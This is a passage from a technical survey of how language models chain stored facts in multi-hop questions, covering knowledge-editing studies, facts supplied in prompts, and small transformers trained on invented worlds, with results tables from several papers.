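GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions correctly before editing. Zhong and colleagues then tried fine-tuning a single layer and two specialized methods: ROME, which rewrites a fact in one feed-forward layer, and MEMIT, which spreads the change over several.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every single fact recalled | Multi-hop questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
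| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% |

Fine-tuning did badly partly because it often failed to teach the facts, but this can't explain the low scores of ROME and MEMIT. GPT-J reached just 19.9% after ROME even when it could write out its reasoning, so latent composition isn't the only problem.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a broader test called RippleEdits, with about 5,000 edits. One edit gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should also name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, and Carminowe as a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name. It should still name his real sister, Tyka Nelson, and give the same answer as before about his mother. Editing methods often failed these tests, and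 putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

RippleEdits also separates two-hop questions by whether the edited fact is the second hop or the first. To name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, the model must recall that Prince founded the label and then give the edited fact. To name the professions of Prince's siblings, it must recall the edited fact, that Carminowe is his sibling, and then Carminowe's profession. The questions about Nadia's favorite language are of this second kind.

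When a question's last hop is the edited fact, a model can answer it without composing anything, because the answer is the name it was just trained to produce. Of the 300 two-hop MQuAKE questions that Shi used to test Qwen 2.5 7B, 241 were of this kind. After ordinary fine-tuning, three models answered 81–89% of such questions correctly. Averaging these questions with the rest can therefore make a model look much better at composition than it is.

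Shi also tested the models on 213 questions that depend on an edited fact, fine-tuning on one edit and its paraphrases at a time. The first column shows how often each model could answer the original question, before the edit changed the bridge entity.

| Model | Before the edit | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54% | 30% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52% | 30% |

Missing facts explain little of this drop. The fine-tuned models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time, and the original models knew 86–91% of the second facts. Results on RippleEdits were similar. Accuracy was 26–30% on questions that pass through the edited fact and 76–80% on questions that end in it, though each model had at most 40 of the latter.

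Even 30% is probably too high, because the answers to 31 of the 213 questions appeared in the training text, as when the answer is Asia and a paraphrase mentions an "Asian country". Without those questions, accuracy after fine-tuning was 20–22%, while accuracy before the edit was still 50–53%.

The models also got credit if the right answer appeared anywhere in a short reply, even if they named the bridge entity first. When Shi required the answer to come in the first clause and rejected replies that named the bridge entity or the old answer, scores fell to 30–37% for the unedited models and 11–21% for the edited ones. After fine-tuning, the models can still compose the new facts to some extent, but much less than their original facts.

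The wrong answers took two main forms. After fine-tuning on the claim that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, Qwen 2.5 7B gave "Latvia" as the official language of her country, stopping at the bridge entity. After fine-tuning on the claim that gelato comes from Portugal, it still gave the pre-edit answer, Rome, as the capital of gelato's country of origin. Shi's patching experiments suggest that the second lookup still works but receives the wrong input from the fine-tuned model.

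A larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, did better both before and after the edit, but its accuracy still fell. On questions that depend on the edited fact, it scored 61% with its original facts and 38% after fine-tuning.

Changing the weights does not always cause such a drop. Shi also tested AlphaEdit, which writes a new fact into early feed-forward layers. The models then correctly answered 46–53% of the questions that depend on the edited fact, almost as many as with their original facts. But when only the second hop had changed, they answered just 6–12% correctly. Feng and colleagues' account predicts this pattern for a fact stored only in early layers.

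## Composing a fact in the prompt with a stored one

A developer can also state the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. The model then has to combine it with a stored fact, and the fact in the prompt can be either the first hop or the second.

| Order | Prompt | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt first | Lena's favorite language is Scala. Who created Lena's favorite language? | Find Scala in the prompt, then recall Martin Odersky |
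| Memory first | Martin Odersky's neighbor is Lena. Who is the neighbor of the creator of Scala? | Recall Martin Odersky, then find Lena in the prompt |

In the prompt-first order, attention can copy Scala to the end of the question in an early layer, leaving the later layers to recall who created it. The feed-forward layers can also begin recalling facts about Scala at the token "Scala" itself, which may give the model a head start. Shi argues that the second lookup needs the bridge as an entity, whereas fine-tuning stores a new fact as an answer to output. If so, a bridge entity named in the prompt should already be in a usable form.

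The memory-first order is more constrained because the model has to recall Odersky from "the creator of Scala" early enough for attention in a later layer to search the prompt for his name. That search has to match the name recalled from the weights with the name in the prompt. When both facts are in the prompt, both copies of the name come from the text.

Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, point out another difficulty with the memory-first order. In the prompt-first example, the stated fact and the question both mention Lena, so the fact is obviously relevant. In the memory-first example, the model must recall Odersky before it can identify whose neighbor the question is about.

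On the other hand, the answers to memory-first questions are easier to guess, because they are in the prompt, while the answers to prompt-first questions have to come from the weights. If Lena is the only neighbor mentioned, a model can name her without recalling anything about Scala.

Most studies test only one order. RippleEdits includes both, and so do Yamin and colleagues' experiments on small transformers. Neither tests both orders on a current model, with the same facts and without written reasoning.

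### A stated rule about an unstated category

Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues (2020), in *Leap-Of-Thought*, tested the memory-first order on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. RoBERTa had to judge whether a statement such as "A whale has a belly button" was true. The prompt contained the rule that mammals have belly buttons but not the fact that whales are mammals. It also contained distractors, such as the rule that fish don't have belly buttons. The model could answer only true or false, so it couldn't reason in writing.

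RoBERTa was first fine-tuned on about 31,000 examples, half of which left out the linking fact. When trained without that half, the model always answered "false" if the linking fact was missing. The test used different subjects and properties from the training data, and half of its statements were true, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model and training | Statement only | Rule in the prompt, category recalled | Rule and category in the prompt |
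|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on this task | 65.2% | 88.8% | 99.7% |
| RoBERTa, trained on recall and on reading separately | 65.4% | 79.1% | 98.4% |
| ESIM, trained on this task | 61.3% | 76.1% | 79.8% |

The first column shows how often the model judged the statement correctly without seeing any rule. Adding the rule raised RoBERTa's accuracy by almost 24 points, although the prompt still didn't say that whales are mammals.

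The second row shows that RoBERTa could partly do this without being trained to. Talmor and colleagues trained this version on 50,000 yes-or-no questions about the world and 100,000 questions about rules in the prompt, but never on questions that needed both. The version trained on categories also transferred to a different kind of inference, such as concluding that a hand has atoms because it has cells and cells have atoms. It scored 87% on these when it had to recall one of the facts, compared with 71% when given only the statement.

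To check that the model was using its stored facts, Talmor and colleagues asked it separately whether a whale is a mammal and whether it is a fish. RoBERTa judged statements like the belly-button one correctly 99.7% of the time when both answers were right, but only 13% of the time when both were wrong. A score this far below chance is good evidence that the model was applying the rule to the wrong category rather than ignoring the prompt. Stating the correct categories in the prompt wherever the model had one wrong raised overall accuracy from 88.8% to 98.3%.

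They also replaced the real properties with imaginary ones, such as being a "group-1". The model could not have learned in training whether a toucan is a "group-1", so the statement alone gave no clue to the answer. RoBERTa still scored 77% overall, and 95% when it had the relevant facts right.

These results show that a model can use a recalled fact to select a fact from its prompt. But the task is easier than most memory-first questions, because the prompt names both mammals and fish. The model only has to choose which fits whales better, not produce "mammal" unaided. Word association probably helps, since ESIM, an older kind of network whose only prior knowledge was a set of word vectors, also did better when the prompt included the rule. RoBERTa can also use the later word "whale" when it processes "mammal", which GPT and Llama models can't do.

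### Editing through the prompt

In RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues compared changing a model's weights with adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "Imagine that Nicholas Carminowe would have been the sibling of Prince." They kept only questions the model had answered correctly before the edit and limited each response to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for written reasoning.

When the edit is in the prompt, the question about the professions of Prince's siblings is prompt-first, and the question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records is memory-first. The table shows the accuracy of a GPT-3 model from 2022 with the fact in its prompt.

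| Stated fact | Prompt first | Memory first |
|---|---|---|
| Real and recent | 100% | 91.3% |
| False, about a randomly chosen entity | 83.3% | 89.7% |
| False, about a popular entity | 86.1% | 65.6% |

The prompt-first scores are more impressive, because GPT-3 could often have answered the memory-first questions by repeating the one new name in its prompt. Its score of only 65.6% on memory-first questions about popular entities is therefore surprising. The original answers to those questions may have been stored especially strongly in the model's weights and interfered with the new ones. The two columns also contain different questions, so the order may not explain the differences between them.

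Stating a fact in the prompt usually worked better than writing it into the weights. On questions whose first hop was a real, recent fact, the 7-billion-weight LLaMA answered 75% correctly with that fact in its prompt and 48% after ROME edited it into the weights. GPT-NeoX, an older model with 20 billion weights, did better after ROME on the same kind of question, scoring 54% compared with 29% with the prompt. On popular entities, however, it scored 92% with the prompt and 29% after ROME.

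The two methods also failed in different ways. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from LLaMA for each method, across all the kinds of question in RippleEdits. With the fact in the prompt, 71% were non-answers such as "unknown" or "a mystery". After editing with ROME, 45% were non-answers, and wrong names or unrelated text were more common.

On MQuAKE, Zhong and colleagues also got better results by supplying edited facts through the prompt. Their system writes out each question as a series of single-hop questions and retrieves an edited fact when one is needed, so it doesn't test latent composition.

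### Removing the first document

Huang and colleagues tested the memory-first order more realistically by removing the document containing the first-hop fact. They tested both questions where Qwen2.5 7B could recall that fact and questions where it couldn't. If the model can combine a stored first hop with a second hop stated in the prompt, removing the document should hurt performance less when the model has stored the fact.

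The table shows accuracy on two-hop questions before and after they removed the document.

| How the model answered | First hop not stored | First hop stored |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 26.0% → 20.8% | 33.6% → 33.3% |
| With written reasoning | 40.3% → 14.8% | 40.2% → 30.0% |
| Directly, after fine-tuning | 63.9% → 36.2% | 57.5% → 52.2% |

Removing the document lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 28 points when the model hadn't stored the fact, but by only 5 when it had. This suggests that the model could usually recall the missing bridge entity and look it up in the remaining documents without written reasoning. Fine-tuning hadn't trained it to fill in a missing hop, because the documents in the fine-tuning data included every fact it needed.

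The untuned model lost almost nothing when the first hop was stored in its weights, but this is weaker evidence because the model depended so little on the document anyway. With written reasoning, it relied on the document more, and having the fact stored made up for much of the loss.

Some of this apparent recall may be guessing. The fine-tuned model answered 36% of the questions correctly even when the first fact was in neither the prompt nor its memory. The questions whose first fact it had stored may be about better-known entities, which could also make their answers easier to guess. On questions with three or four hops, removing the first document often made little difference even when the model didn't know the missing fact, so those questions can't show whether it used its memory.

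### Passages that suppress recall

A passage in the prompt can also make a model less likely to use facts stored in its weights. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) built a test called ECHOQA to measure this in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*. It distinguishes four ways a passage can relate to a stored fact, illustrated here with the fact that the Earth is spherical.

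| Relation | Passage | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | The Earth is spherical. | What shape is the Earth? |
| Complementary | Z-man was born on Earth. | What shape is the planet where Z-man was born? |
| Conflicting | The Earth is flat. | What shape is the Earth? |
| Irrelevant | The Earth orbits the Sun. | What shape is the Earth? |

Only complementary questions require the model to combine a fact in the prompt with a stored one, and the examples Cheng and colleagues give are prompt-first. They tested six models on scientific, factual and commonsense questions, keeping only the questions whose stored facts the model had recalled correctly. The questions were multiple-choice, with "unknown" as one of the options, and the models could reason in writing.

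The results were worst on biology questions about invented organisms. The table shows how often models chose "unknown". The ordinary instruction already told models to combine the passage with their own knowledge, and the stronger one added that the passage was not sufficient.

| Model | No passage | Passage, ordinary instruction | Passage, stronger instruction | All facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
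| o1-preview | 66% | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 60% | 27% | 8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 76% | 68% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 63% | 24% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 59% | 34% | 13% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 40% | 81% | 74% | 29% |

Every model except o1-preview chose "unknown" more often with the passage than without it, even though the passage supplied the missing fact. Most models also became less accurate. They did much better with all the facts in the prompt, so the reasoning itself wasn't too hard for them.

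The comparison with no passage is a little misleading, because "unknown" is a sensible answer when there is no passage. Other answers were often guesses based on a name, such as that a "dogcat" resembles dogs and cats. Cheng and colleagues looked at 200 questions that Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly without the passage but incorrectly with it. In 93.5% of them, the model relied on the passage and the listed answers, and its output even described the information as insufficient. The passage therefore stopped some successful guessing, but it also didn't lead the model to use the stored fact needed to complete the chain.

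Irrelevant passages caused a similar problem, although these questions needed only one stored fact and no composition. On questions about general facts, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50% of the time under the ordinary instruction, and Llama 3.1 70B 55%. When instructed to write down what they knew before answering, all six models chose "unknown" less than 5% of the time. The models could recall the facts, but under the ordinary instruction they often did not go beyond the passage to answer.

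Models were about twice as accurate on commonsense questions as on scientific ones. Cheng and colleagues think this is because commonsense facts appear more often in training data. They suspect that the suppression comes from post-training, which teaches models to answer either from a passage or from memory but rarely from both.

A later experiment supports the idea that models need practice in combining facts from the prompt with stored ones. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) taught a small Qwen model to answer questions about invented people from memory and, separately, from passages. The model learned each skill well but scored only 24% to 35% on questions that required both, even though it could write out its reasoning. These questions took two to five hops, which partly explains the low scores.

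Direct training on the combined questions raised accuracy to 90% on familiar chains of relations, but accuracy was 18% when a chain included a relation the model had never practiced. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers, helped it combine the two sources on unfamiliar chains as well, but worked well only if the model had first learned both separate skills.

Suppression also depends on what the question asks for. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models true sentences about a topic, such as the Boeing 717, and asked them to describe that topic. With longer prompts, about a third of the statements in the models' answers came from memory. So models do add stored facts to a passage, at least when they have no definite question to answer and no "unknown" option to choose.

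### Passages that contradict memory

If a passage contradicts a stored fact, the model has to select one of the two before it can combine anything. Ignoring the stored fact may be correct in that case, but it is always a mistake when the passage complements the stored fact.

Recent models usually accept a statement that contradicts their stored knowledge when the prompt gives no further instructions. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave models one false sentence followed by a question about the same fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. When the models had already given their own answer, they followed the false sentence about 85% of the time. When told to use their own knowledge, the five models tested followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time.

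Instructions to ignore a passage don't always work, however. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested GPT-5.2 with a passage in its prompt and instructions to answer from memory alone. The model explained its reasoning before choosing an answer. It scored 89% when the passage agreed with its memory, 34% when the passage gave a plausible alternative, and 72% when the alternative was implausible, such as a dance party causing the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos.

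The plausible passages came from datasets of questions with more than one acceptable answer. Sun and colleagues counted the model as wrong if it changed its original answer, even if the passage justified the change. The low score therefore shows how strongly a passage can influence what a model recalls, but the new answer may sometimes have been right. In ECHOQA, too, most models kept their stored answer in fewer than 10% of conflicting cases under the ordinary instruction.

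A counterfactual premise is harder to handle because the model has to set aside one stored fact while still using another. For example, to conclude that the Eiffel Tower would be in Italy if Paris were, the model must ignore the fact that Paris is in France but still recall that the tower is in Paris.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on chains of causes. Some premises added a link. For example, given that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, the models had to say whether heavy rain would improve his health. Other premises contradicted a known link. In one case, the models had to say whether heavy rain promotes cactus growth, given that it makes deserts expand. The answers were yes or no, so guessing would score 50%.

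| Effect of the premise | Accuracy without fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Repeats a known link | 90–100% |
| Adds a link | 60–75% |
| Contradicts a known link | About 50% |

GPT-5 always reasoned before answering, but this didn't solve the problem, and neither did letting GPT-4o write out its reasoning. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 worked examples raised its score on added links to about 90%, but the model still did poorly on contradictions.

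Some of these failures may be disagreements about the question. Heavy rain would not obviously promote cactus growth just because deserts had expanded, so a model could reasonably say no. The questions about added links are less contentious, but they have a similar weakness, since eating vegetables once would do little for Timmy's health.

Yamin and colleagues avoided such ambiguities by training small transformers on invented facts, represented by symbols. They first trained a model until it could compose stored facts it had never seen combined, then fine-tuned it to accept a premise that changed one of them. The premise could change the first hop, change the second or be irrelevant to the question.

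The model soon learned to repeat the last entity in the premise. This always gives the right answer when the premise changes the second hop, as with "Italy" in the Eiffel Tower question. The model therefore scored well in the memory-first order without needing to recall the bridge entity. It never did well on irrelevant premises, although these made up a third of the fine-tuning examples. For example, given the premise that New York had moved to Canada, it might have answered "Canada" to the Eiffel Tower question.

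The model struggled to learn when a premise should override its stored facts. Fine-tuning hadn't simply damaged its memory, because another copy quickly learned to write out chains of stored facts with perfect accuracy. When Yamin and colleagues included counterfactual questions in the original training instead, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest of the three kinds. They suggest that commercial models tend to make the opposite mistake, relying too much on stored facts, because their developers train them to be factual.

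## What transformers trained from scratch learn about composing stored facts

Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers that learned to compose stored facts they had never seen combined, which much larger models often fail to do. Researchers who train such models on invented worlds can list every fact and composed answer in the training data, so they know whether a correct answer is new to the model.

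Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built an artificial world of facts that several later studies copied. It has 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, 20 for each entity, and each fact links the entity to a randomly chosen one. Every entity and relation has its own token. Written in words, two facts might be "Russ spouse Hay" and "Hay birthplace Showing". The two-hop question "Russ spouse birthplace" would then have the answer "Showing".

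Training included each of the 40,000 facts on its own. Of these, 95% (the practiced facts) also appeared in composed examples, which are two-hop questions with their answers. The other 5% (the isolated facts) appeared only on their own.

In the main experiment, the training data had 273,600 composed examples, or 7.2 for every practiced fact. These covered about 38% of the two-hop questions answerable from the practiced facts, which left plenty for testing. A separate test used questions that chain two isolated facts.

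### The delayed jump from memorizing to composing

An eight-layer transformer fitted more than 99% of this training data after about 14,000 steps, but until then it had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations of practiced facts. Wang and colleagues kept training it on the same data, and its accuracy on these combinations rose to nearly 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this kind of late improvement grokking. But on questions that chain two isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

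Wang and colleagues explain the jump by comparing how much a model must store to fit the training data in two ways. Memorizing everything requires storing 40,000 facts and 273,600 composed answers, while composing requires at most two copies of each fact, one for each hop, or 80,000 items. Memorizing is quicker to learn, but weight decay keeps shrinking the weights during training, which favors the solution that needs less storage. As this explanation predicts, stronger weight decay made the jump come sooner.

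Before the jump, the logit lens already showed the bridge entity, Hay, at the first relation's token in layer 5, but changing that hidden state rarely changed the answer. The model was mostly answering from memorized links between the question and Showing. During the jump, the answer came to depend much more on the layer 5 state.

The timing depended on the ratio of composed examples to practiced facts. With a ratio of 18, the model scored 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. But each practiced fact can be combined with a second practiced fact to form only about 19 two-hop questions that start from it, so this model had seen the answers to about 95% of them. Increasing the number of entities without changing the ratio made no real difference. Larger models needed fewer steps but followed the same pattern.

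### A comparison task that favors stored facts

The same kind of model can use isolated facts if it doesn't need one fact to look up the other. Wang and colleagues trained one to compare two entities, for example by age, and it learned to do this even for entities whose ages had appeared only as single facts. It looked up both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compared them in its upper layers, so one copy of each fact was enough.

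They then made the task harder by withholding some of the ages. Suppose the training data omits Ann's and Dee's ages but says that Ann is older than Bob, Bob is 50, Carl is 40, and Dee is younger than Carl. The model must infer that Ann is older than Dee. Large models got the same facts in their prompts, either all of them or a smaller set retrieved for the question. There were three possible answers (older, younger or the same age), so guessing would score 33.3%.

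| Model | Where the facts were | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Weights | 99.3% | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompt, about 28,000 facts | 28.7% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompt, about 5,400 facts | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompt, about 5,400 facts | 33.3% | 31.3% |

This reverses the usual advantage of facts in the prompt, but the comparison was very uneven because the small model had trained on more than 500,000 facts and comparisons of this kind, while the large models saw them for the first time in the prompt. Gemini's scores with written reasoning were below chance largely because it often concluded that the question had no definite answer.

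The small model had also inferred most of the withheld ages during training, since Wang and colleagues found that it could output them. Each entity with a withheld age appeared in more than 50 comparisons with entities of known age, and only 20 ages were possible. The chance that at least one of those comparisons was with an entity of the same age is about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), and the other comparisons narrow down the remaining ages. The model could then answer a question by comparing two ages, while the large models had to search through thousands of sentences.

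The result shows that training can combine many scattered facts in advance. It doesn't show that stored facts are easier to chain, because comparing two ages doesn't require using the result of one lookup to make the next. The large models also date from 2024.

### The second fact has to be practiced

Wang and colleagues used isolated facts for both hops in their test, so they couldn't tell which hop failed. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) separated the two hops in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, and Zhang and colleagues repeated their four tests on an eight-layer model.

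| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | About 100% |
| Isolated | Practiced | More than 80% |
| Practiced | Isolated | Almost 0% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% |

The model can therefore use an isolated fact as the first hop but not as the second. Ye and colleagues also took some facts that appeared in both positions and removed every example in which they came second. The model could still use these facts as first hops but failed when they were second hops, so it isn't enough for a fact to appear elsewhere in composed examples. The model also learned to answer a question sooner if the question's second fact had appeared more often as a second hop.

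This happens because, when the model trains on "Hay birthplace Showing" as a single fact, the lower layers can use Hay to look up Showing. The answer is available by layer 5, so the upper layers only need to convert it into an output and don't learn that Hay was born in Showing.

Given the question "Russ spouse birthplace", the lower layers retrieve Russ's spouse, Hay, which leaves only the upper layers to look up her birthplace. Those layers have learned to look up facts that came second in composed examples, but Hay's birthplace was not among those facts.

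Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. They first checked whether a single linear function could turn the layer 5 state into the final state. The fit was almost perfect for single facts, as expected if the upper layers only convert an answer into an output, but much worse for two-hop questions.

They then blocked attention across three layers at a time. Blocking the last three had little effect on single facts but reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. Blocking the lower layers did the reverse.

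Finally, they trained the upper layers to look up isolated facts from hidden states like those that two-hop questions produce. This took only 7,750 steps, compared with 3.5 million for the original training, and greatly improved accuracy on both kinds of question that the model had failed. This is the strongest of the three pieces of evidence because the additional training contained no new two-hop questions.

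An isolated first fact causes less trouble because a transformer's hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The state at "spouse" is the same whether the prompt stops there or continues with "birthplace", so learning "Russ spouse Hay" as a single fact trains the same state that the two-hop question uses. Ye and colleagues found that this state gradually came to resemble the states that practiced facts produce for Hay, which the upper layers can already use.

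They call this success illusory because it is a side effect of learning the single facts. But the answers are new to the model and depend on the bridge entity, so it is still composition in the ordinary sense. However, it is fragile, since it appeared when 20% of the facts were isolated but not when 50% or 70% were.

### One copy of each fact or two

If the lower and upper layers each need their own copy of a fact, a model that composes facts should need more storage than one that can reuse a single copy. Johnston and colleagues base their estimates of how much information small transformers hold on this difference. Earlier work had found that a fully trained transformer can store about 2 bits per weight.

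The table shows three ways to answer two-hop questions about N people who each have R relations to other people. The last column is for 10,000 people and the 17 relations in the experiment. It leaves out smaller requirements, such as storing the names.

| Method | Answer to (x, r₁, r₂) | Bits needed | Weights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse one copy | f(f(x, r₁), r₂) | N · R · log₂ N | 1.1 million |
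| Keep two copies | f₂(f₁(x, r₁), r₂) | 2 · N · R · log₂ N | 2.3 million |
| Memorize every answer | h(x, r₁, r₂) | N · R² · log₂ N | 19 million |

Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million weights on worlds of up to 250,000 people. The results were much more consistent with the models storing two copies of the facts than with the alternatives. When the models wrote out the bridge entity before answering, the results were consistent with one copy, presumably because the model can then reuse the same layers for the second lookup.

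The estimates are rough. On single facts, these models stored only about 1.6 bits per weight, and their storage didn't grow linearly with model size. But the models also behaved as though they had two copies of the facts. They could answer an unseen two-hop question only if each of its facts had appeared in the same position in other composed examples.

Johnston and colleagues' models failed even when only the first fact was isolated, which disagrees with Ye's and Zhang's results. Johnston's models were much smaller and often close to their storage limit, which may have left little room for the side effect that Ye and colleagues describe.

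Johnston and colleagues also trained linear functions to find the bridge entity in the hidden states. It was no easier to find in models that composed facts than in models that memorized. But it did appear in the hidden states of Wang's and Zhang's models, so whether it can be detected seems to depend on the model and its training.

When each person had only four relations, very small models never stopped memorizing. They used up their capacity storing separate answers to two-hop questions and learned little about the single facts. They could have done better by composing facts, but they would first have had to lose answers they had already stored.

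### Using the same layers twice

Zhang and colleagues tested a looped transformer whose last four layers share their weights with the first four. The first pass finds Hay, and the second uses the same weights to look up her birthplace. Either hop can then use a fact learned on its own, so the model no longer needs a second copy.

Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights in this way lets a model chain isolated facts, though it learns to do so slowly. Zhang and colleagues' looped model scored 97% when only the second fact was isolated and 84% when both were. An appendix gives about 60% for an eight-layer looped model when both were isolated. Looped models with more layers did better, which may explain the lower score.

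The second pass works only if the weights can use Hay's hidden state in place of the token "Hay". Zhang and colleagues compared the two with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. At the start of the second half of the network, the similarity was 0.81 in the looped model and about 0 in the ordinary one.

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested whether the extra computation alone could explain the improvement. A four-layer model run twice learned to chain isolated facts, but an ordinary eight-layer model, which does the same amount of computation, never did. Running the four layers four times made learning faster, taking about 2,000 passes through the data instead of 7,000. Looped models could also follow longer chains than any in their training data when given more loops at test time,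 but too many loops made their answers worse.

Looping doesn't always work this well. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used two invented worlds with the same relations but different entities, and gave composed examples for only one. The looped model scored 71.1% on new questions about that world and 8.3% on the other. In Zhang's and Kohli's experiments, the isolated facts involved entities that had also served as bridges in composed examples, whereas no entity in Fu's second world had done so.

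The first loop identified the correct bridge entity, to which the logit lens then gave a probability of almost 100% in both worlds. But the hidden state was quite different from the vector that the entity's own token would have supplied, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. When Fu and colleagues replaced the state with an equal mixture of the two, accuracy approached 100% in both worlds without further training.

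Their DiscoLoop model makes a similar correction automatically. Between loops, it adds to each hidden state an average of all the token vectors, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. It scored nearly 100% on both worlds. In a version of the test written in English, it scored about 95% on the world without composed examples, where the ordinary looped model mostly failed.

Fu and colleagues also trained models with 440 million weights on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven general benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for an ordinary looped model. This shows the design works for normal language modeling, but the benchmarks don't measure how well a model chains stored facts.

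### Changing the training data instead

Karmim and colleagues kept the ordinary transformer and changed its pretraining text. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts, such as a birthday and a university, plus one friend and one enemy. One group of people also appeared in composed text, while the rest appeared only in ordinary biographies. Each person's friend and enemy came from that person's own group, so nobody in the biography-only group was a bridge entity in training.

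The composed text came in several formats. Some named the bridge entity, while others left it out, as in a sentence that gives the birthday of Zinedine's friend without naming the friend. After pretraining, Karmim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the people in the first group and tested it on everyone else.

| Composed text in pretraining | Two-hop accuracy, people in composed text | Two-hop accuracy, other people |
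|---|---|---|
| Sentences naming the bridge entity | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences omitting it | 54% | 1% |
| Both, in sentences and as bare lists of relations | 76% | 1% |

No format helped with people who had never appeared in composed text. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model learned associations about particular people from the extra text, not a general way to compose facts. Even the 76% may not reflect composition, because if the pretraining text had already given the birthday of Zinedine's friend, the model could answer by recalling that sentence. Accuracy on three-hop questions was only about 1%.

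They also conclude that a model must see a person in composed text before it can compose facts about that person. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found an exception. They trained an ordinary eight-layer transformer on a smaller version of Wang's world, with 200 entities. The training data repeated each single fact with a meaningless token in front, which moved its relation to the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. The model then learned to chain facts it had never seen in a composed example, with complete accuracy.

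Both groups of facts had to appear in the new format. The model failed if only the isolated facts did, or if the training data had no composed examples. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the shared format connects the isolated facts to the ones the model was trained to compose. It isn't clear how this gets the facts into the upper layers, because the lower layers still have access to the entity and can retrieve the answer themselves.

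### How far this applies to models trained on ordinary text

These worlds probably contain far more composed examples than ordinary text does. Zhang and colleagues interpret Wang's results to mean that the delayed jump requires a ratio of at least about 5.4. They put the ratio at about 0.5 for a standard set of two-hop questions drawn from Wikipedia. When Roman Abramov and colleagues raised that set's ratio to 6.25 by adding facts, a transformer learned to answer new combinations of practiced facts but still failed on isolated facts.

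Zhang and colleagues got a high ratio from real facts by choosing a densely connected part of Wikidata, centered on 100 people. Looped models trained on it scored 74–79% when only the second fact was isolated and 62–66% when both facts were. The repair therefore works on real facts written in English, but these facts are much more interconnected than most.

Results from the small models may also explain why the questions about Russ failed. Balesni and colleagues' 450 practice couples supplied 900 single facts and 450 two-hop questions, again a ratio of 0.5. They acknowledge that this may have put too little pressure on their models to learn to compose facts. A higher ratio might not have helped with Russ, because Hay's birthplace was an isolated fact.

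Practice may also explain why large models compose facts better through countries than through years. It doesn't easily explain why Gemini 3 Pro often answered Greenblatt's questions correctly, since ordinary text rarely combines the unrelated facts those questions require. Large models may need less practice than small ones, or they may store common facts in more of their layers, as OLMo seemed to do with fine-tuned facts.

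Ye and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary guidance about large models, since those models know far more and may combine facts differently. Karmim and colleagues argue more confidently that size can't make up for missing examples, and they cite the compositionality gap in models with up to 175 billion weights. But that evidence comes from GPT-3, and the gap has since narrowed considerably in larger and newer models.

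There is less evidence about looping in large models. In one test on invented facts, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that looped models learned to answer multi-hop questions from fewer examples than ordinary models with the same number of weights.

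## Why a recalled entity often fails to start the second lookup

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why large pretrained models fail to chain facts stored in their weights. First, the model may identify the bridge entity (the one that links the two facts) too late, when few of the layers that could look up the second fact remain. Second, the first fact may be stored in some of the model's layers but not in the ones that do the chaining. Third, the model may represent the bridge entity in a form that it can output as an answer but can't use to look up another fact.

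### Timing

Biran and colleagues traced when each entity appears in six Llama and Pythia models. They compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they decoded the hidden states at the end of "Imagine", where the model has read enough to identify John Lennon, and at the final "is", where it has to produce Yoko Ono.

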